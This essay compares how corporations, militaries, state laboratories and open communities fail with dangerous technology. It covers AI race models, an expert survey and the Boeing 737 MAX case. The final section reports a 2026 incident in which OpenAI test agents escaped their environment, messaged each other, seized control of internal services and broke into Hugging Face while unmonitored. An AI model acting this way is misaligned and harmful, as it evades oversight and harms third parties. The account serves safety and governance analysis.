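# How corporations, militaries, state laboratories and open communities fail with dangerous technology, and what it implies for AI

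## Four kinds of developer, five kinds of failure, and how to read the record

Over the past century, companies, armed services, government laboratories and loose groups of volunteers have all built technologies that can kill many people or disable systems on which many people depend. Boeing builds airliners, the US armed forces keep nuclear weapons, Soviet laboratories grew anthrax for use in war, and volunteers maintain software that runs on a large share of the world's servers. All four kinds of organisation have had accidents or come close to them, and all four now build or use artificial intelligence (AI). People who expect AI to become dangerous disagree about which kind should build it. Some would have a government take over the most advanced work, some would leave it with companies under regulation, and some would publish it so that nobody holds a monopoly. They disagree partly about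 values and partly about a factual question that can be studied through past cases, which is whether the kind of organisation that builds a dangerous technology makes some catastrophic failures more likely than others.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares ways to organise advanced AI and reports no consensus among specialists. Corporate projects are the most feasible because several already exist, but they would leave a private company making decisions for all of humanity. A national project would be more secure, but a government could misuse it to undermine democracy. A partnership between allied governments and companies would fall between the two in security. Judgements like these mostly concern projects that do not exist yet, so some of the only evidence is how similar organisations handled earlier technologies.

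### Who pays, who can stop the work and who can look

A corporation develops a technology with private money and expects to profit from it. A military developer is an armed service that builds, buys or operates the technology for use in war. A state laboratory is a research or production body that a government owns or directs for civilian or military purposes. An open community consists of researchers, volunteers or firms that publish their work so that anyone can copy, change and use it.

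| | Who pays | Who can order a stop | Who can inspect | What becomes public | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | Investors and customers | Executives and the board; a regulator or court where the law allows | Staff, invited auditors, any regulator with a legal right of entry | What the company chooses to publish and what the law makes it disclose | OpenAI |
| Military developer | Taxpayers, through the defence budget | Commanders, the defence minister, the head of government | Military inspectors, legislators with security clearance | Little | The Pentagon, with its Maven targeting system |
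| State laboratory | Taxpayers, through a ministry or agency | The ministry or agency in charge | Government auditors, sometimes a separate regulator | Anything from full scientific papers to nothing | The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, maker of the Falcon models |
| Open community | Volunteers, donors, sponsoring firms and states | Nobody, once copies are out | Anyone with the skill | Most of the work | DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models |

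OpenAI builds frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. DeepSeek builds open-weight models, which means it publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Companies that publish weights usually still keep their training data private, so outsiders can examine the model more easily than how it was made.

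In preventing catastrophes, the power to stop work matters at least as much as the power to inspect it. An outside check is a person or body independent of the developer that has both powers, and many real arrangements provide only one. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as amounting partly to "police yourselves". The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord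 sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop. An auditor working on voluntary terms can inspect and advise, but the company decides what to do in response.

Real developers rarely fit a single row of the table. Companies supply armies, and some want to do more of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists proposals from AI companies for partnerships with the US government, including models tuned on classified intelligence and nuclear data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes how the French state, as part of its 2021 AI strategy, paid the core developers of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library with more than 3.5 billion downloads. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which are funded as corporations but publish their models as an open community would. Developers can also have mixed motives. Mistral, a French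 company, presents its open-weight models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). When something goes wrong at a developer like these, whose money was at risk and who could have ordered the work to stop explain more than the type of organisation does.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that private companies were building powerful AI with very little government oversight, whereas governments had a large part in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. The longest record with technologies of comparable power therefore belongs to states, but corporations now do most of the work on AI.

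### From a fault in the organisation to a catastrophe

Each of the five failures is a fault in how people organise their work, and several more things have to go wrong before anyone dies.

Racing means cutting safety work to finish before a rival. It usually starts with a deadline that somebody else has set. Managers shorten the slowest tests, a defect survives into the finished product, and the product goes into wide use before anyone finds it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe an AI defect that would slip through in just this way: a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing, and diverges from what its makers intended once it is in use. The less cautious the developer, they argue, for instance because of competitive pressure, the greater the risk that humans lose control of the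 system. Between states, racing can also end in disaster with no defect at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that if governments believe AI will let its first owner dominate the others, they have an incentive to go to war before a rival gets there. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.)

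Secrecy means hiding dangers or accidents from people who could correct them or protect themselves. Locking up a bomb design or a model's parameters does not count, and may be prudent. Without a warning, pilots keep flying, doctors treat the wrong illness, neighbours stay where they are and other developers repeat the mistake, because they believe nothing has happened.

Concentration of power means a few people gaining control of a decisive technology without effective checks. They use it to escape limits such as courts, elections and other countries' armies, after which nobody can reverse what they do with it. People in power have always needed others to work, think and consent, and those others can refuse. Older weapons left this limit in place, but AI may weaken it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) relays the argument that the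 limit weakens as AI replaces the people who could refuse.

Diffusion is the spread of a dangerous capability to people whom nobody can stop from using it. A developer publishes a method or loses control of it, copies multiply, and eventually someone who has one wants to do harm. By then the developer cannot recall the copies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that open release of highly capable models would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for example by helping them make biological weapons. The size of that increase depends on what those people could do without the open models. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* argues for assessing marginal risk, the danger that openness adds to that from closed systems and existing technology.

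Accountability is weak when no one can be made to prevent a harm, answer for it or pay for it. The developer keeps the gains from working fast or cheaply while outsiders bear the losses, so the fault remains and the next version exposes more people to it. Saeri and colleagues' expert panel saw this pattern in AI. The experts rated users and the public as the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility shared among many parties can end up "held by none". Weak accountability also encourages developers to race. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger from a laboratory's hurrying that falls on others.

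### A model of racing

Racing is the easiest of the five failures to model mathematically. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that studies of AI competition still cite. Each team has a capability, which measures how fast it could build the technology with no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between teams ("enmity" in the original). At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

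Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by d, and suppose the leader picks safety s. The follower has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, because the leader's system works with probability s and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e. Or it can overtake by skipping precautions. To make up the gap it has to set its own safety below s − d, so winning is worth slightly less than s − d. Overtaking pays only if

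s − d > (1 − e)s

which rearranges to s > d/e. Above that level the follower undercuts, the leader trims its own safety to get back in front, and the two ratchet each other down. They stop at d/e, where the follower would sooner lose than take the extra risk. The leader gains nothing by going lower, since it is already winning. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader ends up at the smaller of 1 and d/e.

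Let d = 0.2. With e = 0.2, the ratio is 1 and the leader takes every precaution. With e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With e = 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. In the middle case, if the leader held safety at 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by conceding and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The teams' skill and the technology are the same in all three cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from how the teams view each other.

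Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk across races in which each team's capability is random. If capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5 and hostility is at its maximum, their formula gives an 83% chance of disaster for two teams and 92% for five. They were surprised to find that knowing about capabilities can increase the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chances fall to 75% and 90%.

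In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, all teams are equally hostile to one another, and a disaster hurts them all equally. There is no regulator or other outside check, no engineer who refuses to sign off, and no thief who copies the design. Of the five failures, the model covers only racing. Its percentages follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) changes some of the earlier assumptions and, as a result, some of the conclusions. It models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a shared risk of ruin. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond only to current capabilities and safety. When the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both racing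 and mutual restraint can last, and at high risk the paper's racing strategy breaks down while restraint survives. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This differs from the 2013 result on information because of timing. When teams choose only once, knowing that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners and no chance to respond later. When firms can keep adjusting, each can respond if the other speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters both from doing so. The newer result seems more relevant to a comparison of developers, since real developers watch and respond to each other. It implies that mutual restraint is harder to sustain with a secretive developer.

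*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a simpler game, where each player is either always safe or always unsafe. If the chance that an unsafe player loses everything is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is for both players to be unsafe. Above about 92%, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. In between, either outcome can persist, so the result depends a lot on what each player expects of the other.

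Gan's model bears more directly on types of developer. In an illustrative scenario, three competing laboratories pass through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed rule would lengthen that stretch to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace without any rule, because none could get ahead. Gan concedes that real publication is later and less complete. The model also defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it includes the benefit of openness in ending the race but not the harm malicious users could do with the findings. An open community might well race less than a corporation and still be more dangerous.

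### Companies, states and hostility

The size of e depends on what losing would mean for the developer. A company that loses a market can sell something else or find a buyer, and its shareholders live in the economy that a disaster would wreck. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives similar reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory to disaster. It also studies a contract that would lower hostility further, in which firms promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits. If they pledge half, and value the donations as highly as their own profits, effective hostility halves. In the example with d = 0.2, e would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would drop from 60% to 20%.

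Governments may think they have more to lose. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, many advocates of racing fear that an authoritarian state would use AI to dominate the world permanently. One such advocate, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Anyone who believes that has an e close to 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a similar claim from President Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" States also have no higher court that could reliably enforce a promise to share the winnings.

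Still, e measures people's beliefs, which can be wrong or change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers completely. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Companies can also invoke hostility between states when it suits them. OpenAI, for example, has opposed some AI rules, including some on copyright, arguing that they would hurt American prospects against China. The expectation that states race more recklessly than companies is therefore reasonable but conditional, and it needs to be tested against the cases.

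### What 272 experts expected

No formula gives the probability that a real race ends badly, so estimates have to rely on judgement. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Two of the 24 risks in the study are close to racing and concentration of power.

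| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 on current practice (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic safety measures | Panellists claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 80 |

A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The panel seems to have thought racing was easier to fix than power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall, but power centralisation started slightly higher and fell less. One panellist said this was because the companies and institutions developing AI are often the ones best placed to capture its benefits.

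There is some reason to doubt these numbers. The panellists are specialists in AI risk with no particular record as forecasters, some of them volunteered, and each rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though they used a far higher threshold of 800 million deaths. The categories are also too broad to show which type of developer is worse. Competitive dynamics covers companies and "state-like actors" together, and power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of benefits, which is much milder than a few people escaping all control.

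### Reading past accidents

Counting accidents by type of developer would mislead, and secrecy would cause the worst distortion. Suppose an open operator and a secretive one each have ten accidents, but the public learns of nine at the open operator and only two at the secretive one. The open operator would appear more than four times as dangerous. A clean record at a closed weapons laboratory is therefore weak evidence of safety.

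Developers also differ in exposure. An operator of a hundred reactors will have more accidents than an equally careful operator of five. Where reactor-years or flights are recorded, dividing accidents by them corrects for this. For AI, it is hard to choose a unit, which could be a model, a user or an hour of unsupervised work.

The record also includes near misses. When a bomb falls out of an aircraft without exploding, several safeguards have failed and one has held, so both admirers and critics of the air force can cite the incident. Investigators cannot always tell whether good design or luck prevented the explosion, and the difference matters. Counting near misses together with disasters would hide the distinction, but leaving them out would discard most of what is known about nuclear weapons. Some dangers have hardly any history to count. Saeri and colleagues mention misalignment (AI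 that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and power centralisation among the risks for which estimates are hard to calibrate because past frequencies are lacking.

Overlap between types also makes failures hard to attribute. If an army strikes the wrong building with the help of a company's software, the same event could count against the military developer, the corporation or both. Famous cases are also not a random sample, because they are famous for having gone badly. A handful of them can show how a failure came about and whether a check would have caught it, but not how often such failures happen.

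Four facts about each case still make comparison possible. The first is the pressure on the people involved, such as a rival, a war, a delivery date or the wish to publish first. The second is whether an outside check existed, whether it could both inspect the work and stop it, and whether anyone used it. The third is the recorded harm in deaths, injuries or losses, with near misses counted separately. The fourth is the disclosure delay, the time between an accident or the discovery of a danger and its public acknowledgement. This delay is the most direct measure of secrecy available, but it has the same bias as the accident counts, because nobody can measure it for an accident that is still hidden.

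## Corporations: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX passenger jets crashed within five months, killing everyone on board, after software that most of the model's pilots had never heard of pushed the planes' noses down. Few corporate failures are so heavily documented, and the fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and its language is often accusatory. But the staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and their findings about what Boeing knew rest mostly on the company's own emails.

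### A deadline set by Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with new engines that burned less fuel. American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets in July 2011. A month later Boeing's board approved a competing jet, the 737 MAX, which would put new engines on an airframe that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967.

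Boeing could have designed a new aircraft instead. The industry analyst Richard Aboulafia, whom the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites, estimated that this would cost around $10 billion, against about $3 billion for putting new engines on the old design. Boeing could have afforded the difference. It spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019, according to the economist William Lazonick, which together is more than eight times that difference. But it lacked time, because a new design would have taken years longer while Airbus collected the orders.

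Keeping the old airframe could also reduce pilot training. If the MAX flew enough like the previous model, the 737 NG, pilots could switch after a short computer course, with no time in a simulator. Airlines liked this because simulators were scarce and pilots can't fly passengers while they train. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on this contract, and at least $391 million if Southwest used all its options.

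The chief project engineer told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective", and it affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed as a cross-check on its sensors. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have triggered simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need simulator training, although the FAA was still questioning that presumption and did not rule for another two years. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote in 2017 that the company would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require it.

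The program was also under schedule pressure, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, to save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one set of electronics tests and considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. Boeing was like the trailing team in the race model, except that passengers would bear most of the risk.

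### One sensor, and a growing amount of power

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different place, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

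A small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS read one of the two vanes. If the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could tilt it back with switches on the control column, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later. To end the cycle, they had to flip two cutout switches, which removed power from the stabiliser's motor, and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

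A single broken vane could therefore put a healthy aircraft into a series of dives. Boeing accepted this because it did not class MCAS as safety-critical and counted on the pilots as the backup. Federal guidance was based on the assumption that they would react within four seconds. In a simulator session in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing copied that finding into at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but left the design as it was. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing still delivered it with that vulnerability.

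In the meantime MCAS had become much more powerful. The first version was for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when sensors showed both a steep angle and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. Test flights then showed handling problems at low speed as well. In March 2016 the programme's two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed. Because g-force is not a useful signal at low speed, a reading from one vane was now enough to trigger the system, which could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

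Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed. The chief project engineer, one of the two people who approved the change, later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised. After a test flight that June, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but said that a pilot countering MCAS could gradually end up with the plane badly out of trim, which later happened in both crashes.

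### What the FAA and the pilots did not know

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim because, according to the minutes, calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it delete MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, but its officials did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Federal prosecutors later alleged that Boeing had kept essential details from the FAA group that evaluated pilot training (JURIST, *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy*, 2021).

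Boeing was also slow to disclose a defect in a warning light. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two vanes disagreed, a strong sign that one had failed. In August 2017 Boeing reported to its supplier that the alert did not work on most of the fleet (the eventual figure was more than 80%). Boeing decided to wait for a software update planned for 2020. Staff drafted a notice to airlines, but Boeing never sent it, and by the time of the first crash it had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work. A manual it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as though it worked.

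The disclosure delay was more than 14 months for the alert and almost seven years for the ten-second test, from November 2012 to a congressional hearing in October 2019. No rule required Boeing to give the test result to the FAA or to airlines, so the longer delay may well have been legal.

### Inspectors on the company's payroll

The FAA must approve an aircraft's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. The agency has too few engineers to check every part of a modern jet, so for decades it has delegated much of the work. Under delegated certification, Boeing employees known as authorised representatives decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet its rules. There is a reasonable case for this, since the people who work on an aircraft every day understand it better than a visiting official can, and certification would take far longer without them.

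This arrangement is weak because the same person answers to the regulator and draws a salary from the company. A whistleblower gave the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives. Of those who replied, 39% reported "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. One representative endorsed the 2013 plan to present MCAS as part of Speed Trim. At least four knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another raised the right concerns in 2016, about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, but only inside Boeing, where test pilots discounted them.

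The FAA was formally a complete outside check on Boeing, but it had delegated much of the inspecting to the company and had not been shown the danger posed by MCAS. It did not carry out its own detailed analysis of the system until January 2019, after the first crash, and its draft report found no breach of the regulations. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour at least once, over lightning protection on the 787. In a later survey of the agency's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought it delegated too much to industry, and 49% did not expect it to address safety concerns.

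### Two crashes and a forecast

The first crew to encounter the fault survived. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished vane to a Lion Air MAX, and on the next flight MCAS forced the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The captain logged several warnings after landing but did not mention the switches. The next morning the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and 13 minutes after take-off the jet crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

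Indonesian investigators published their final report a year later and listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises their conclusion as a chain of events that Boeing set off but that would not have ended in disaster without other failures, including maintenance faults and pilot errors. The FAA also shut down the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the vane. Airliners have to survive ordinary mistakes by mechanics and crews, so these failures don't excuse the design, but they do mean that several organisations, including Boeing, could have prevented the crash.

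Within ten days of the crash, Boeing and the FAA had each warned pilots that a bad sensor could make the nose pitch down. Neither warning named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. Boeing first described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they had asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that, if the software was left unchanged, MCAS could cause another 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the fleet's lifetime. The agency still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on a correction, and said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify grounding it. The decision was more defensible than it now looks, because 15 crashes spread over decades imply a small risk in any few months, and pilots now had instructions. But the instructions only helped if crews diagnosed the problem quickly, and Boeing had not shared the test that gave the best evidence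 that they might not. A year later, the FAA's head of aviation safety told congressional staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa in clear weather. Soon after take-off, the left angle-of-attack vane began giving false readings. MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the nose down, activated four times, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. The MAX remained grounded in the United States until November 2020.

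### What Boeing paid

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. A Justice Department official said Boeing's employees had chosen "the path of profit over candor", according to Xinhua's *U.S. Justice Department fines Boeing 2.5 bln USD for coverup* (2021). The company admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion in return for a deferred prosecution. DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021) reported that $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total. Prosecutors charged one individual, the former chief technical pilot, and a Texas jury acquitted him in 2022.

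The case then went on for five more years without the company going to trial, a sequence set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December a judge rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. According to Fortune (2025), the new deal came to $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor.

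The judge dismissed the charge that November. He said he had no authority to refuse, although in his view the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The families appealed. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had respected the families' rights to be consulted, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

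Bereaved families have fared better than shareholders in civil court. In 2026 an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on flight 302, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Investors who accuse Boeing of concealing the MAX's dangers have lost the right to sue as a class, at least for now, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

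Boeing's commercial losses from the grounding were far larger than its criminal penalty. In January 2020 the company put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, over 70 times the penalty it received in 2021. Losses on that scale should deter other manufacturers, but the risk of them did not deter Boeing, perhaps because the people who set the schedule in 2012 were weighing orders they were sure to lose against a disaster they did not believe would happen.

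### Why flying is safe anyway

Companies build most of the world's airliners and fly most of its passengers, and flying is among the safest ways to travel. In 2024 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or about one in every 5.8 million. In 2023 it counted one. These figures show that the profit motive does not reliably lead to disaster. Airbus was competing for the same customers as Boeing, and its A320neo has had no crashes comparable to the MAX's two.

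Part of the explanation is that the people who investigate a crash are usually not the ones who built, flew or approved the aircraft. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an accident happens leads the inquiry and other countries can send representatives. Its purpose is to prevent the next accident, and assigning blame is left to the courts. For flight 610 Indonesia led and Australia took part, as ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records. (ATSB is Australia's transport safety bureau.)

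Foreign participation in crash investigations matters because a national investigator can have interests too. Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and when Ethiopian investigators published their final report on flight 302 in December 2022, the American and French agencies objected publicly that it paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The United States also had an interest because Boeing is an American company, so readers have reason to compare all three accounts.

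Reporting rules are meant to catch faults before they cause a crash. US airlines must immediately notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents, and manufacturers must report certain defects to the FAA. The MAX shows that the success of these rules depends on which details get reported. The Lion Air captain's log left out the one action that had saved his aircraft, and Boeing did not have to disclose its test result. In December 2020 Congress narrowed the gap in manufacturers' disclosure with a law that requires them to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

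Liability gives companies a financial reason to be careful, and it can also force them to disclose information. The Jeju Air crash of December 2024 killed 179 people, and victims' families are suing Boeing in the United States over an older model, the 737-800. The Korea Times' *Why Jeju Air crash victims' families are taking Boeing to US courts* (2026) reports that the families hope to obtain Boeing's design records through discovery, the procedure by which each side must hand over documents. A settlement can prevent this, and the criminal case against Boeing ended without a public trial to test the evidence.

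### A corporate fault or a failed check

There is a good argument that the fault was corporate. Boeing agreed to the discount clause, refused simulator training and relabelled MCAS because it wanted to sell aircraft. In 2018 a supervisor at the MAX factory, a retired naval officer, told the programme's general manager that the military would halt production over safety problems like the ones he was seeing. By the supervisor's account, the manager replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization".

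But every manufacturer has a commercial motive, and most of their aircraft do not crash. The MAX differed in that its design was dangerous and the regulator relied on Boeing's own employees to report dangers. Boeing eventually made a simple fix. MCAS now acts only if both vanes agree, activates once, and never pushes harder than the pilot can pull. An FAA engineer who knew how the 2016 version worked could have demanded the same changes before the aircraft carried passengers. On this evidence, the failure of regulatory oversight explains the crashes better than the fact that Boeing is a corporation.

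The two explanations overlap, however. The committee concluded that Boeing's influence had weakened the FAA, so Boeing helped cause the poor oversight that failed to restrain it. Regulators in China and Europe were further from that influence and grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, but they too waited for a second crash, although they had the power to act after the first. Like the FAA, they did not have Boeing's test results.

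## Corporations: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in injured nobody, so it was a near miss compared with the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. But OpenAI worked under even less supervision than Boeing. The FAA could ground an aircraft, while no law governed the security of an AI company's internal systems (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI alone decided when to run its tests, when to stop them and what to tell people afterwards.

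### A hacking test without monitors

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in popular programs (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI runs tests like this to learn how dangerous a model is and what protections it needs. In July it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a research model it has not released. It ran them as tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can use a computer to work through a task on their own.

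OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that stop its models from helping with dangerous hacking. The reason was sensible, since a model that refuses a task reveals little about whether it could do it. But the tests also lacked other protections that customers' versions have, including standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do, but did not run them on these tests. They would not have spoiled the measurement, because they only read. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

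### Six weeks of warnings

The agents had been misbehaving since the spring. OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training and used Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online | Around this time an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and getting forbidden internet access |
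| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded a shared internal service until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
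| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The decision to restart on 7 July is the hardest to defend. Two days earlier, responders had discovered that agents under test had taken over a piece of the company's infrastructure. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and let the tests go on. The leaders in charge of that response did not know that the agents had been using the service to exchange messages, although one team had seen this in May and the responders of 27 June had seen it again. Similarly, Boeing's chief project engineer approved a stronger MCAS without knowing about the test pilot's ten-second reaction, although somebody in the company knew about it.

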